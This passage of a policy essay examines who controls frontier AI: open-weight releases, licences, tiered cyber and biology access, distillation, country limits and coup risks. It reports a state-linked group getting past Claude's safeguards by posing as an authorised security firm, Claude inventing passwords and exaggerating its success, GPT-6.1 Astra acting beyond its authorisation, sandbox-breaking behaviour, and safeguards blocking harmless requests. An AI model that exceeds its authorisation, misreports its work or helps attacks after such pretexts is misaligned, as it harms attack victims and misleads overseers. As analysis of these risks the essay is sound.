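The hospital doesn't usually get the training data, so it can't rebuild the model or find out exactly what the developer taught it. If the developer trained the model to avoid certain subjects, the hospital's staff will have to discover this by using it. The hospital doesn't get the next version either. When Meta stopped publishing its best models, companies that had built products on Llama, its earlier family of open models, could keep using the versions they had but had to look elsewhere for a better open model.

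Anyone who runs a model independently also needs powerful enough computers. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a model with 816 billion weights, of which about 42 billion are active at a time. Meta says it can run at home on two Apple Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each, whereas an ordinary laptop has perhaps 16. At one byte per weight, the model would fill about four-fifths of the two machines' memory, and at the memory speed Meta gives, they could produce a few dozen words a second at best. That is plenty for one person, but a company with thousands of customers would need a data centre. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* also mentions the computing resources and expertise that companies need to run such models at scale.

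People who can't afford the machines can rent the same model from a hosting company, and Meta lists seven platforms that offer it. Renting gives them less independence than owning a copy, but if a host raises its prices or closes their account, they can use the same model through another host. A ChatGPT user in that position would have to switch to a different model.

### What the licence allows

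Developers usually publish weights under a licence, which sets out what people may legally do with them. Under Meta's Llama licences, a company that already had more than 700 million monthly users when a model was released needed Meta's permission to use it. The licences prohibited certain uses for everyone, and later versions required products to display the words "Built with Llama". Meta did not license Llama 4, released in 2025, to individuals or companies based in the European Union. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the most widely used definition of open source, therefore disputed Meta's use of the term.

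These conditions restrain only people who are afraid of being sued. A criminal can ignore the list of prohibited uses, and the model will work just as well. The commercial conditions are more effective because large companies have lawyers who check licence terms. The limit of 700 million users hardly affected anyone except Meta's biggest competitors, so Meta could share Llama with millions of developers without supplying Google or Apple.

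Other developers use Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets people use, change and sell the model as long as they keep the legal notices and mark their changes. In practice, someone with an Apache-licensed model doesn't need further permission from the developer.

### Meta's second-best models

In July 2024, when Meta published Llama 3.1, Zuckerberg wrote an open letter predicting that open models would overtake closed ones, as the free operating system Linux had overtaken commercial versions of Unix. He thought open models would be safer because more people could inspect them. He also didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed system, as it had long depended on Apple's. The largest Llama 3.1 model was Meta's best at the time, so publishing it was the company's strongest sign of commitment to open models. But by Zuckerberg's own account, Meta lost little by giving its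 models away, because it didn't make its money by selling access to them.

After Llama 4's disappointing reception, Zuckerberg hired a new team, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Its first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026 as a closed product. *Life After Llama* describes this as a pivot away from open weights, but Zuckerberg said at the time that the Muse family would include "new open source models", according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026).

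He started to keep that promise on 10 August, the day he published *The Future is for Everyone*, when Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer. The model has 30 billion weights and is small enough to run on a laptop, according to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026). *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (Hugging Face, 2026) recommends it to people who want a coding tool or personal assistant that keeps their data on their own devices. Meta released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (Willison, 2026) welcomed as an improvement on the "janky Llama licenses of old".

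Glimmer is some way behind Meta's best model. Meta trained it to imitate the larger Muse Spark, and DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Glimmer* reports that Glimmer does not count as frontier AI under Meta's safety framework, which rates its biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks as moderate or lower.

Meta promised the same day to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a more powerful model, within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). It took more than nine weeks. By then Meta had released Muse Spark 1.3, and Constantin's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company would not say whether it would open that model too. Constantin adds that the European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some duties, but the exemption does not cover frontier models. It therefore reduces paperwork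 only for companies that open more modest models.

On 12 October Meta launched two models, which its *Muse Wonder* (2026) calls "our most capable models", and offered them only as a service. Griffin (2026), in *Meta says new Muse model reaches AI frontier after aggressive push*, quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, as calling them "true frontier models". Three days later Meta published Muse Spark Open, apparently the open-weight model it had promised in August. Meta said it did so because "we want everyone to have access to the best models", although it had kept the weights of the better models it had just launched. According to Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, Wang said that for security and performance reasons Meta generally does not open-source its most advanced technology.

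Muse Spark Open, the better of Meta's two open models, has the tighter licence. The new Muse Model License has "limited commercial terms", which Meta says let "many developers" use the model for free, so others presumably have to pay or ask. Meta is still giving away a lot, because it could have gone on charging for every use of the model. Nathan Lambert, who follows open models closely, considers it the strongest American open model by a wide margin (Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*).

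Meta's next release was Muse Ember, on 9 November. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) recommends it for the repetitive work that agents do all day, and Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* gives the price as ten cents per million input tokens (words or pieces of words). Meta had just judged the much larger Muse Spark Open safe enough to publish, so danger is probably not why it kept Ember on its own and its partners' servers. A likelier reason is that Meta now sells access to AI models, which Zuckerberg said in 2024 was not its business. Publishing a model now costs Meta more than it did then, because it may lose a customer whenever a developer runs their own copy.

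None of this contradicts his August promise, which was only to release "some" open models. It fits less well with his warning that leading labs might keep powerful models for themselves. Meta can reply that anyone may pay to use Wonder, but those users depend on Meta as ChatGPT's users depend on OpenAI, and the independent copies that could check Meta are of an older model.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

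OpenAI first held back a model's weights in February 2019. It feared that people would use GPT-2, its new text generator, to produce fake news and spam, so it published only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November, after saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay gave researchers several months to study the smaller versions. OpenAI could have stopped at any stage, but it couldn't have withdrawn weights it had already published, so a staged release is useful only if the dangers of the full model are already visible in the smaller ones.

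After GPT-2, OpenAI didn't publish the weights of another language model for more than five years. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b under Apache 2.0, with a short usage policy. The larger model can run on a single data-centre chip, and the smaller one on a good laptop. Before the release, OpenAI's researchers tried to make the larger model dangerous by training it further in biology and hacking, as an attacker might. They concluded that even then it wasn't dangerous enough for OpenAI's own rules to require stronger safeguards.

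That is the right test for open weights, because a determined attacker will remove the safeguards. It also shows why OpenAI's best models are unlikely to pass it for long. Two days after gpt-oss, OpenAI launched GPT-5, which was considerably better, but did not release its weights. In October 2025 it published two more open models, called gpt-oss-safeguard, for websites and companies that want to sort harmful content by their own rules. These are useful, but they do not give people a share in superintelligence.

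Anthropic gives the most explicit reasons for caution. In a post for Anthropic on 27 July 2026, Amodei wrote that open models potentially carry more risk than closed ones because it is very difficult to apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw weights after releasing them. He also mentioned research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on "modular training strategies" that may make open models safer. These strategies would presumably keep dangerous knowledge in a part of the model that a developer can remove before publishing the rest.

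These are good reasons not to publish the best Claude model, but they don't explain why Anthropic has published none. Amodei calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and the Claude of 2023 must be far weaker than models that anyone can now download, so releasing it would hardly help a criminal. Anthropic may fear that old weights would reveal how it trains its models, or help attackers find tricks that also work on the current Claude. It may also see no commercial benefit. Amodei's post was about government policy rather than his own products, but Anthropic could contribute to this public good at little risk if it wanted to.

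### The open letter of July 2026

Amodei wrote the post because people were accusing Anthropic of wanting the government to ban its free competitors. The dispute began with Kimi K3, a very large open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July. According to the newsletter The State of AI, the model's near-frontier results became a talking point in Washington within days. The State Department had already warned American companies about Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 21 July that the United States could sanction foreign models found to be stealing from American companies.

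According to PPC Land, a marketing trade site, Axios reported that US officials had considered ways to restrict Chinese models. The Commerce Department considered putting Chinese labs on its Entity List, which would have effectively cut off American access without a licence. The White House considered letting companies host Chinese models only if they accepted liability for security breaches. Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped both plans. One unnamed source said that leading AI labs or their allies came to the administration every three to five months with a proposal to ban open-source models.

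On 24 July a group of companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first version had 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that PPC Land counted 77 and that there were 235 by 2 August. Google and OpenAI signed late, and Anthropic did not sign.

The signatories argue that open weights let a small business or university use advanced AI without paying frontier prices for every task, create competition among developers and cloud companies, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since the developer loses control of the model and modified versions are hard to trace. But they think defenders need models comparable to the attackers', and that closed models can also fail, in ways outsiders cannot detect. They add that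 if everyone relies on a few closed models, each is a single point of failure.

Many of the signatories have something to gain. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, Microsoft rents out servers, and Hugging Face hosts the files. That doesn't make them wrong, and their point about dependence also explains how a downloaded model differs from a free assistant. The signatories ask the government for more computing power for researchers, shared training resources and no premature restrictions, but none of them promises to publish a model, so OpenAI could sign without changing anything it does. The day before the letter appeared, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told journalists that "having more models is a good thing", although Fortune (2026) notes that he did not directly oppose a ban.

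David Sacks, the investor who has advised Trump on AI, wrote that leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". Amodei replied: "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models." He thinks forbidding American companies to use Chinese models would achieve little, because people planning attacks "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", and because the most dangerous model might be one that its makers train in secret and give only to China's army and Ministry of State Security. Instead he wants to stop China from getting advanced chips, as in his plan for a coalition. He also wants to stop large-scale copying of American models and to require safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, whether open or closed.

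There is no good reason to doubt the denial, and PPC Land's summary of the Axios report doesn't name Anthropic as one of the labs that lobbied for a ban. But mandatory testing might have some of the same effects as a ban. If a model could explain how to make a dangerous virus but its developer has trained it to refuse, the hosted version might pass the test, because the developer can also watch for attempts to get round the refusal. The open version should fail, because anyone who downloads it can train the refusal away. American companies might also lose access to the next Kimi if Moonshot doesn't submit it for testing. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require Beijing's agreement.

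Under Amodei's rules, the strongest open models could disappear while equally capable hosted ones stayed on sale. That might be the right result for a model that could help start a pandemic, if the tests were good. Amodei expects biology to favour attackers, so he doesn't accept the signatories' assumption that wide access helps defenders more, and he wants tests to settle the question. But outsiders would need to know who sets the pass mark, since Anthropic competes with the developers whose models would fail.

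The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights* also makes a more personal criticism of the company, recalling that in June, when Washington switched off Anthropic's most powerful model, Anthropic made much the same argument on its own behalf. No government could have switched off a model that was already on thousands of private computers, which is both what people like about open weights and what frightens Amodei.

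### Learning from other people's models

Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another. When a language model writes, it assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Meta made Glimmer by training it to imitate the probabilities Muse Spark produced. A small model learns more from these than from finished text, because they also show how likely the other words were. An outsider with an ordinary account usually sees only the text, but can still ask millions of questions and train a model on the answers. This takes much less compute than developing the same abilities from scratch.

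Distilling one's own model is uncontroversial, but in February 2026 Anthropic published an account of what it said was a large-scale campaign to distil Claude. Ars Technica reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the American government for help. Amodei argues that distillation lets Chinese companies partly evade the restrictions on chips. He thinks it can bring them within a few months of the American frontier, but not ahead of it. Anthropic closes the accounts it catches, but PPC Land paraphrases a footnote in which the company admits that it often identifies them only after much of the copying has happened, and that the copiers use large numbers of fake accounts.

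In his August letter for Meta, Zuckerberg defended the principle that people can "learn from anything you can observe". He added that American labs already face restrictions on training data that foreign labs escape, and that the United States cannot lead in open source if it also restricts distillation. The more moderate July letter called distillation a normal technique but accepted that unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models are a legitimate concern, which targeted laws and contracts should address. Amodei endorsed that remedy, so the two sides mainly disagree about when ordinary learning becomes theft.

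AI companies are in an awkward position to complain about others training on their models' outputs, since they trained their own models on other people's books and websites, often without permission. Still, opening thousands of accounts under false names to collect outputs is different from reading a public website. Meta's position has changed with its interests. Until mid-2024, while it had the leading American open model, its licence forbade using Llama's outputs to improve other language models. It began defending this practice after it fell behind.

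Distillation affects the distribution of power because it transfers abilities from closed models to open ones. If the closed labs stopped it, or let only a few customers use their best models, open developers would have less to learn from and would probably fall further behind. Amodei would count this as a success against China, but it would also hurt everyone outside China who downloads Chinese models.

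### Four months behind

Many companies let others run their models independently, and Chinese developers supply most of the best open models. In September 2026 Xiaomi, better known for its phones, said that its MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. That put it just ahead of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 at 45 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 44, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*. For rough comparison, Mint gives 36 for both Meta's Ember and Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, in November. The best open models therefore seem to be ahead of the cheaper hosted ones.

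Meta claims that Muse Spark Open rivals the leading Chinese models and sometimes outperforms them, according to The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition*. Lambert, however, thinks the gap between the best American and Chinese open models has only shrunk by about half, which makes the American ones "behind but relevant". Excluding Muse Spark Open and Beam, the first model from the American company Reflection, he counts more than 20 Chinese open models that beat the best Western one. When he wrote, the French company Mistral had announced another strong model, Large 4, but had not released its weights.

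Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. This gap hardly matters for many purposes. If the best AI from last spring would have met a hospital's needs, the hospital can now use a similar open model that nobody can withdraw.

The lag of open models matters more where people compete. Zuckerberg prizes even a two-month lead over rival labs, and by that standard the users of open models do not have comparable AI. A company four months ahead in finding software flaws could search everyone else's systems before the owners could run an equally good model themselves, although they might rent one. If AI begins to improve itself and progress speeds up, a four-month lead will also mean a larger difference in ability than it does today.

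The estimate also favours open models in some ways. Outsiders can measure only the closed models that companies have released, and a company may be using a better one internally. The best open models are also too large for most people's computers. Someone running AI entirely on a laptop has to use a model of roughly Glimmer's size, and so is even further behind OpenAI's customers than the owner of two Mac Studios is.

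For safety, however, a lag of four months may be too short. If a closed model became able to guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, its developer could limit access and watch for misuse, but by Epoch's estimate an open model might be able to give the same guidance about four months later. That may be enough time to repair important software, but Amodei estimates that a defence against a new pathogen takes years. A longer lag would give governments more time to prepare, though it would leave users of open models with less of the power that Zuckerberg wants them to have.

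It is also uncertain whether the lag will stay this short. Moonshot and Zhipu have made no binding promise to keep publishing their best models, and the Chinese government may one day prefer to keep those models in the country. In mid-October Lambert noted that people in the industry were wondering what was happening at both companies, since Moonshot had released nothing major after July and Zhipu nothing after August. If they stopped publishing, their existing models would keep working but gradually fall behind. A company can also stop by its own choice, as Meta did when it published no major language model from April 2025 to August 2026.

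## Who gets to use the strongest models, and on whose terms?

A developer that keeps its best model on its own servers can also give different people different levels of access, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. Their own staff use a new model first, vetted organisations can use nearly all its abilities, and the paying public gets the same model with some abilities blocked, mostly in hacking and biology. Zuckerberg thinks restricting capabilities leads to centralisation, although Meta has held back a model too.

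### One model under two names

Anthropic started with the most exclusive arrangement. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software, and offered it only to selected partners such as Apple and Nvidia. The partners in this programme, Project Glasswing, were supposed to protect their software against AI cyberattacks, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*. By early June roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries had access, eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* reports.

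On 9 June Anthropic released a new model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, while Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as the same model "with the safeguards lifted in some areas", was for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), when Fable's users asked for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, the system passed the request to an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and acknowledged that the safeguards would sometimes catch harmless requests.

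Anthropic has kept this arrangement in the versions that followed in September and November. Paying subscribers can use Fable 5.2, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists developer prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the same prices, so a customer can't get Mythos by paying more. Security teams and life scientists have to apply through verification programmes, and Anthropic decides whom to accept.

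For most purposes, the public loses little by using Fable 5.2 instead of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, and an accountant would probably never notice the difference. A security tester would notice immediately, because Fable blocks requests to write exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) and Opus 4.8 answers instead. A biologist might notice too, because Fable blocks most biology research tasks. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 and considers the new safeguards just as robust. If they are, many of the earlier blocks did not prevent any harm.

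Anthropic also lets business customers outside the verification programmes use the restricted model, Mythos 5.2, but only through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and tracks whether anyone has fixed them. A bank can find weaknesses in its own software this way without being able to ask Mythos for help breaking into another bank. This seems a sensible compromise, though the bank depends on Anthropic for every scan.

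### Who counts as a defender?

OpenAI runs a similar system called Daybreak, which it divided into two tiers in August 2026. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends Daybreak Blue to most defenders, for work such as reviewing code, analysing malware and checking fixes. Daybreak Red gives experts models that OpenAI has trained specially for cybersecurity, so they can attack systems with the owners' permission. Members of either tier must verify their identity, secure their accounts, make legal attestations, and accept monitoring and limits on use, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches*.

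People whom OpenAI has vetted for its Daybreak Blue tier get hardly more help with attack techniques than the public does, while Daybreak Red members get far more. OpenAI tested its models on requests for advanced hacking, such as getting past a login or combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them with its standard safeguards and 2% for Blue users. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red members could use, completed 95%. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports some security researchers' complaint that such limited help puts them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

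OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules on dangerous abilities. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. In one expert assessment, Astra produced a chain of exploits that let it run commands on a computer as soon as its browser opened an HTML file.

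Two days later OpenAI began selling Astra anyway, with those abilities restricted. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of Daybreak organisations got access first, and that paying ChatGPT customers and developers would follow "in the coming days". OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* prices the model at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and OpenAI said Daybreak Blue members would get that access later.

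OpenAI warned other customers that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks that seem unrelated to cybersecurity. It also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests with prompts designed to get round the rules on hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but about one attempt in twelve still got through, and attackers can try repeatedly. OpenAI therefore adds classifiers that check requests and answers, and it applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky.

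Even vetted customers don't all get the strongest model at the same time. On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to "select customers" of Daybreak Red, with the rest to follow over the coming weeks, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. On the same day, it opened the previous model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, to all Red customers. A restricted model may thus reach more people once a better one exists, while the better one goes first to a smaller group.

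Vetting gives the companies a power similar to that of a licensing authority. They decide whether a volunteer who maintains widely used free software, or a campaigner who checks journalists' phones for government spyware, counts as a defender. OpenAI seems to want to be generous. It accepts individuals as well as organisations, and has promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months for users including state and local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks and nonprofits. Security firms can also use its cyber models for their customers. But a company can usually refuse access without giving reasons or defending them in court, whereas a public authority refusing a licence would normally have to do both.

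### Limits by country

Nationality also affects access. In June 2026 the American government put export controls on Mythos 5, and Anthropic temporarily withdrew both it and Fable 5. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Newsroom*, but Mythos 5 returned only for a set of government-approved American organisations. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 was also limited to certain American organisations when it came out in September. Project Glasswing had included organisations in more than 15 countries, so some foreign members apparently couldn't upgrade when their American counterparts could. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic mentions only "vetted organizations", without specifying nationality.

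Anthropic also restricts access by ownership. It had never offered Claude in China, but Chinese companies could use it through subsidiaries elsewhere. In September 2025 it barred any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in countries where it doesn't sell, wherever the subsidiary itself operates. A games studio in Finland with a majority owner in Shenzhen, for example, may not use Claude. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, and that subsidiaries might help their parents build competing models.

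An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* at the time that the rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. That is stronger evidence that Anthropic means what it says than an essay about democracies, although keeping rivals away from Claude also has commercial value. It's harder to say how much the rule achieves. Honest companies will obey it, but people who open accounts under false names, as the distillers of Claude did, won't disclose their parent company. The Finnish studio can also download a Chinese open model that is almost as good.

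OpenAI doesn't offer its services in China either, and has blocked developers' traffic from there since July 2024. Zuckerberg speaks of delivering superintelligence to billions of people around the world, but Meta has also restricted access by region, for example by withholding Llama 4 from companies and individuals based in the European Union. A promise to everyone from any of the three companies may therefore exclude people in some countries.

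### What the companies keep for themselves

Employees get a model before customers do because somebody has to test it, but they also use it for their own work. OpenAI says that its staff had Astra "weeks before launch" and used it to edit a promotional video and to find the cause of slow sessions in its programming product. eWeek reports that Anthropic's scientists used the unrestricted Mythos 5 to speed up parts of their protein design work roughly tenfold. Biologists elsewhere were using Fable, and the system would have passed many of their questions to a weaker model.

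In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model that it had not released. Anyone can read the manuscripts, and mathematicians can check the proofs, but only OpenAI chooses which problems the model works on. This may be a good arrangement for mathematics, since a theorem is useful to anyone who understands it. It would be less good for medicine, where patients with a rare disease would want some say over what the model worked on.

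A company may also keep a model back because it doesn't work properly. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because it wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization". The model sometimes did things nobody had allowed, which is a reason to keep a model from staff as well as the public. OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, to paying users on 17 November.

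The public's access is sometimes only slightly behind the companies' own. On 29 September, less than four weeks after Astra's launch, OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol, which it describes as having "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of the price. As long as that continues, the companies' private lead in ordinary work will be modest. Outsiders have a harder time judging the lead in restricted subjects and in whatever the unreleased models can do.

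Zuckerberg objects more strongly than anyone to leading labs hoarding powerful models. In his August letter for Meta, he called this "the most dangerous scenario" and rejected responsibility and safety as excuses for it. A month later, the Free Press Journal reports, he wrote that Meta had delayed its model Muse by several months to strengthen safety and security. During that delay, Meta kept a powerful model to itself and gave safety as the reason, which he had rejected as an excuse in August.

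He can fairly say that the delay was temporary and that other labs had models at least as good. But OpenAI and Anthropic could defend their own delays in much the same way, and nobody outside a company can tell a delay from hoarding until the model comes out. Meta now sells access to Muse Spark 1.3 and its newer Muse Wonder through an interface, which ends the secrecy but leaves Meta in control. In the letter, he also warns that slowing American releases "even by a month" could put American leadership at risk. He was writing about government policy, and no government made Meta wait. But a delay that Meta chose would lose the country just as much time, so he must think that some delays are worth it.

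### How exclusive access could help a small group seize power

Researchers with no stake in Meta share part of his worry. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, argue that once AI is more capable than humans, a very small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy. Political or military leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them, which is close to Amodei's fear that too few people would control such systems. The heads of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that armies and governments later adopt. Senior people in a company or government could also keep superhuman abilities in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking to themselves, and use them to gain enough power to take over.

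Suppose a company director wanted to use his exclusive access to a model against his opponents. A conspirator today needs hackers, lawyers, strategists and propagandists, and any of them may refuse or go to the police. The director could instead run thousands of copies of the model in those roles and involve hardly anyone. He could read his opponents' email, learn which officials are vulnerable to blackmail, and plan each step better than the people trying to stop him. Others would be slow to react because they wouldn't know that such abilities existed.

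No current model makes this possible, and competition helps to prevent it. GPT-6 Cyber and Mythos 5.2 came out within a week of each other, so neither company could rely on the other's customers being defenceless. But both companies expect AI to speed up AI research, which could let one of them pull ahead. Its chief executive may be right that he would never abuse such a lead, but his successor might.

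Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought want AI projects to share their strongest systems with several independent parties, enforce rules against misuse, and audit models for secret loyalties. Unlike Zuckerberg, they don't ask for the strongest systems to go to everybody. Their proposal suggests that widening access matters most at the beginning. If only one company has a powerful hacking model, sharing it with 200 independent organisations lets each of them find out what it can do and prepare for it. Extending access from those 200 organisations to a billion people adds far less protection against a coup, but creates most of the danger from criminals.

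Project Glasswing and Daybreak somewhat resemble what Forethought recommends, but it matters who the members are. Anthropic ran the Mythos 5 programme in collaboration with the American government. Large technology companies and power grid operators are sensible partners for repairing software, but they may not want to confront a government that licenses them or buys from them. Judges, opposition parties, newspapers and foreign governments would make better watchdogs, but the programmes weren't designed for them. Members also see only what the company chooses to show them, so it can keep an unreleased model to itself however many partners use the released one.

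### How wide release could help attackers

Most of the evidence for restricting access comes from the companies, but some of it is hard to dismiss. According to CNA, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its maker, classified as high severity. The model also helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs much of the internet. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, puts the cost of the Linux search at $1.2 million, or less than $1,300 per flaw, which plenty of criminal gangs and nearly all governments could afford.

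If everyone had received the model on the same day, attackers could have run the same search and exploited the vulnerabilities before defenders had patched them. Reports differ on how much has been patched. The Vanguard USA cites CyberScoop as saying that OpenAI reported all the vulnerabilities and that the software's owners patched them, whereas CNA mentions 304 critical Linux findings that OpenAI has disclosed with proposed patches.

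OpenAI and Anthropic both have a reason to advertise such results, since calling a model too dangerous for the public makes it sound very good. Mozilla's ratings are a partial check on this. Attackers have also used a widely available model in at least one serious attack. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations, with Claude doing most of the work. A few of the break-ins succeeded. The attackers had got round Claude's safeguards partly by claiming to work for a security firm doing authorised tests. Checking users' identities and employers directly addresses that trick. But Anthropic also found that Claude had sometimes invented passwords or exaggerated its success, so the attack doesn't prove that AI had already turned amateurs into experts.

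Zuckerberg could still be right about universal access in the long run. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Anthropic that each round of work on Firefox with Claude "has left fewer, subtler bugs to find", although Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as many as its predecessor. If defenders use a head start to remove the flaws, giving the same model to everyone later will be less dangerous. The restricted programmes could then be the first stage of a policy that ends in the universal access Zuckerberg promises, if the companies widen access afterwards. OpenAI has said it wants to deploy the abilities of models like Astra "broadly for the benefit of all humanity", but has given no date.

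Open models limit how long such a head start can last. If they are about four months behind, as Epoch estimates, attackers will have something similar within about that time, whether or not OpenAI has opened its own model. A company that kept its restrictions for much longer would mainly hold back law-abiding people.

This reasoning doesn't apply to biology, where Amodei expects defences to take years. So Anthropic may have good reason to keep its biology safeguards long after it has relaxed the ones on hacking. Those safeguards would burden ordinary researchers, and a student without the backing of a well-known laboratory may find it hard to pass verification.

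### Whose instructions does the model follow?

People who can use a model don't necessarily control it. OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document, the Model Spec, which ranks instructions by where they come from. OpenAI's rules come first, then those of the business that builds a product on the model, then the user's. A furniture shop can therefore tell its assistant to discuss only furniture, and the assistant will refuse to help a customer with homework. Neither the shop nor the customer can override OpenAI's rule against explaining how to make nerve gas. In a 2025 revision, OpenAI added a promise not to allow people to use its models for mass surveillance or to undermine participation in civic life.

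Anthropic's equivalent is Claude's constitution, which it rewrote in January 2026. It tells Claude to trust Anthropic more than businesses and businesses more than users, but it explains its reasons more fully and asks Claude to use judgement. Anthropic also wrote that Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, and compared this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude is supposed to judge whether a bid for power is legitimate by considering, among other things, whether the person uses fair methods, remains accountable to courts or voters, and acts openly.

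The rule in Claude's constitution against helping with illegitimate power grabs responds to the fear that AI will replace the people who might have refused an order. Suppose an Anthropic executive asked Claude to help him take over the company and then the government. If the training has worked, Claude would refuse, and he would have to get colleagues to retrain it, which would give them a chance to object. The rule is therefore a real obstacle for a lone plotter. It would do much less to stop Anthropic as a whole, because the company could remove it, and the constitution also tells Claude not to resist when the company legitimately corrects or retrains it.

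Outsiders also can't easily check whether every version of Claude follows the rule. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and acknowledged that some specialised ones don't fully fit it. Mythos and Fable are the same underlying model, so Mythos presumably treats coups the same way, but outsiders can't test a model that Anthropic keeps internal. That is probably the best argument for the independent audits that Forethought recommends.

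OpenAI has published its Model Spec and Anthropic its constitution, and both companies train their models to follow these documents. Models still depart from them, as GPT-6.1 Astra's disregard for its instructions suggests, but users can compare a model's behaviour with its developer's intentions and complain about the difference. Meta's rule that an agent should serve its user's goals rather than the company's is less developed. Zuckerberg states it as a principle and promises that Meta "will focus heavily" on it, within legal and safety boundaries that his letter does not define.

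The approaches would differ if a mayor asked her agent to find a pretext for postponing an election that she expected to lose. According to its constitution, Claude should refuse if the aim is to avoid facing the voters. An agent that shares the mayor's goals should help her unless the request crosses one of Meta's boundaries, and good lawyers may be able to keep it legal. But an agent with strong views about legitimate power may be wrong, or may reflect the politics of the people who trained it. Zuckerberg's example of the model that wouldn't help to write a letter about standardised tests is a minor case of the same problem. A reasonable person could want the mayor's agent to refuse and the school's agent to obey, but someone has to write a rule that distinguishes the two requests.

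### Meta's private mode

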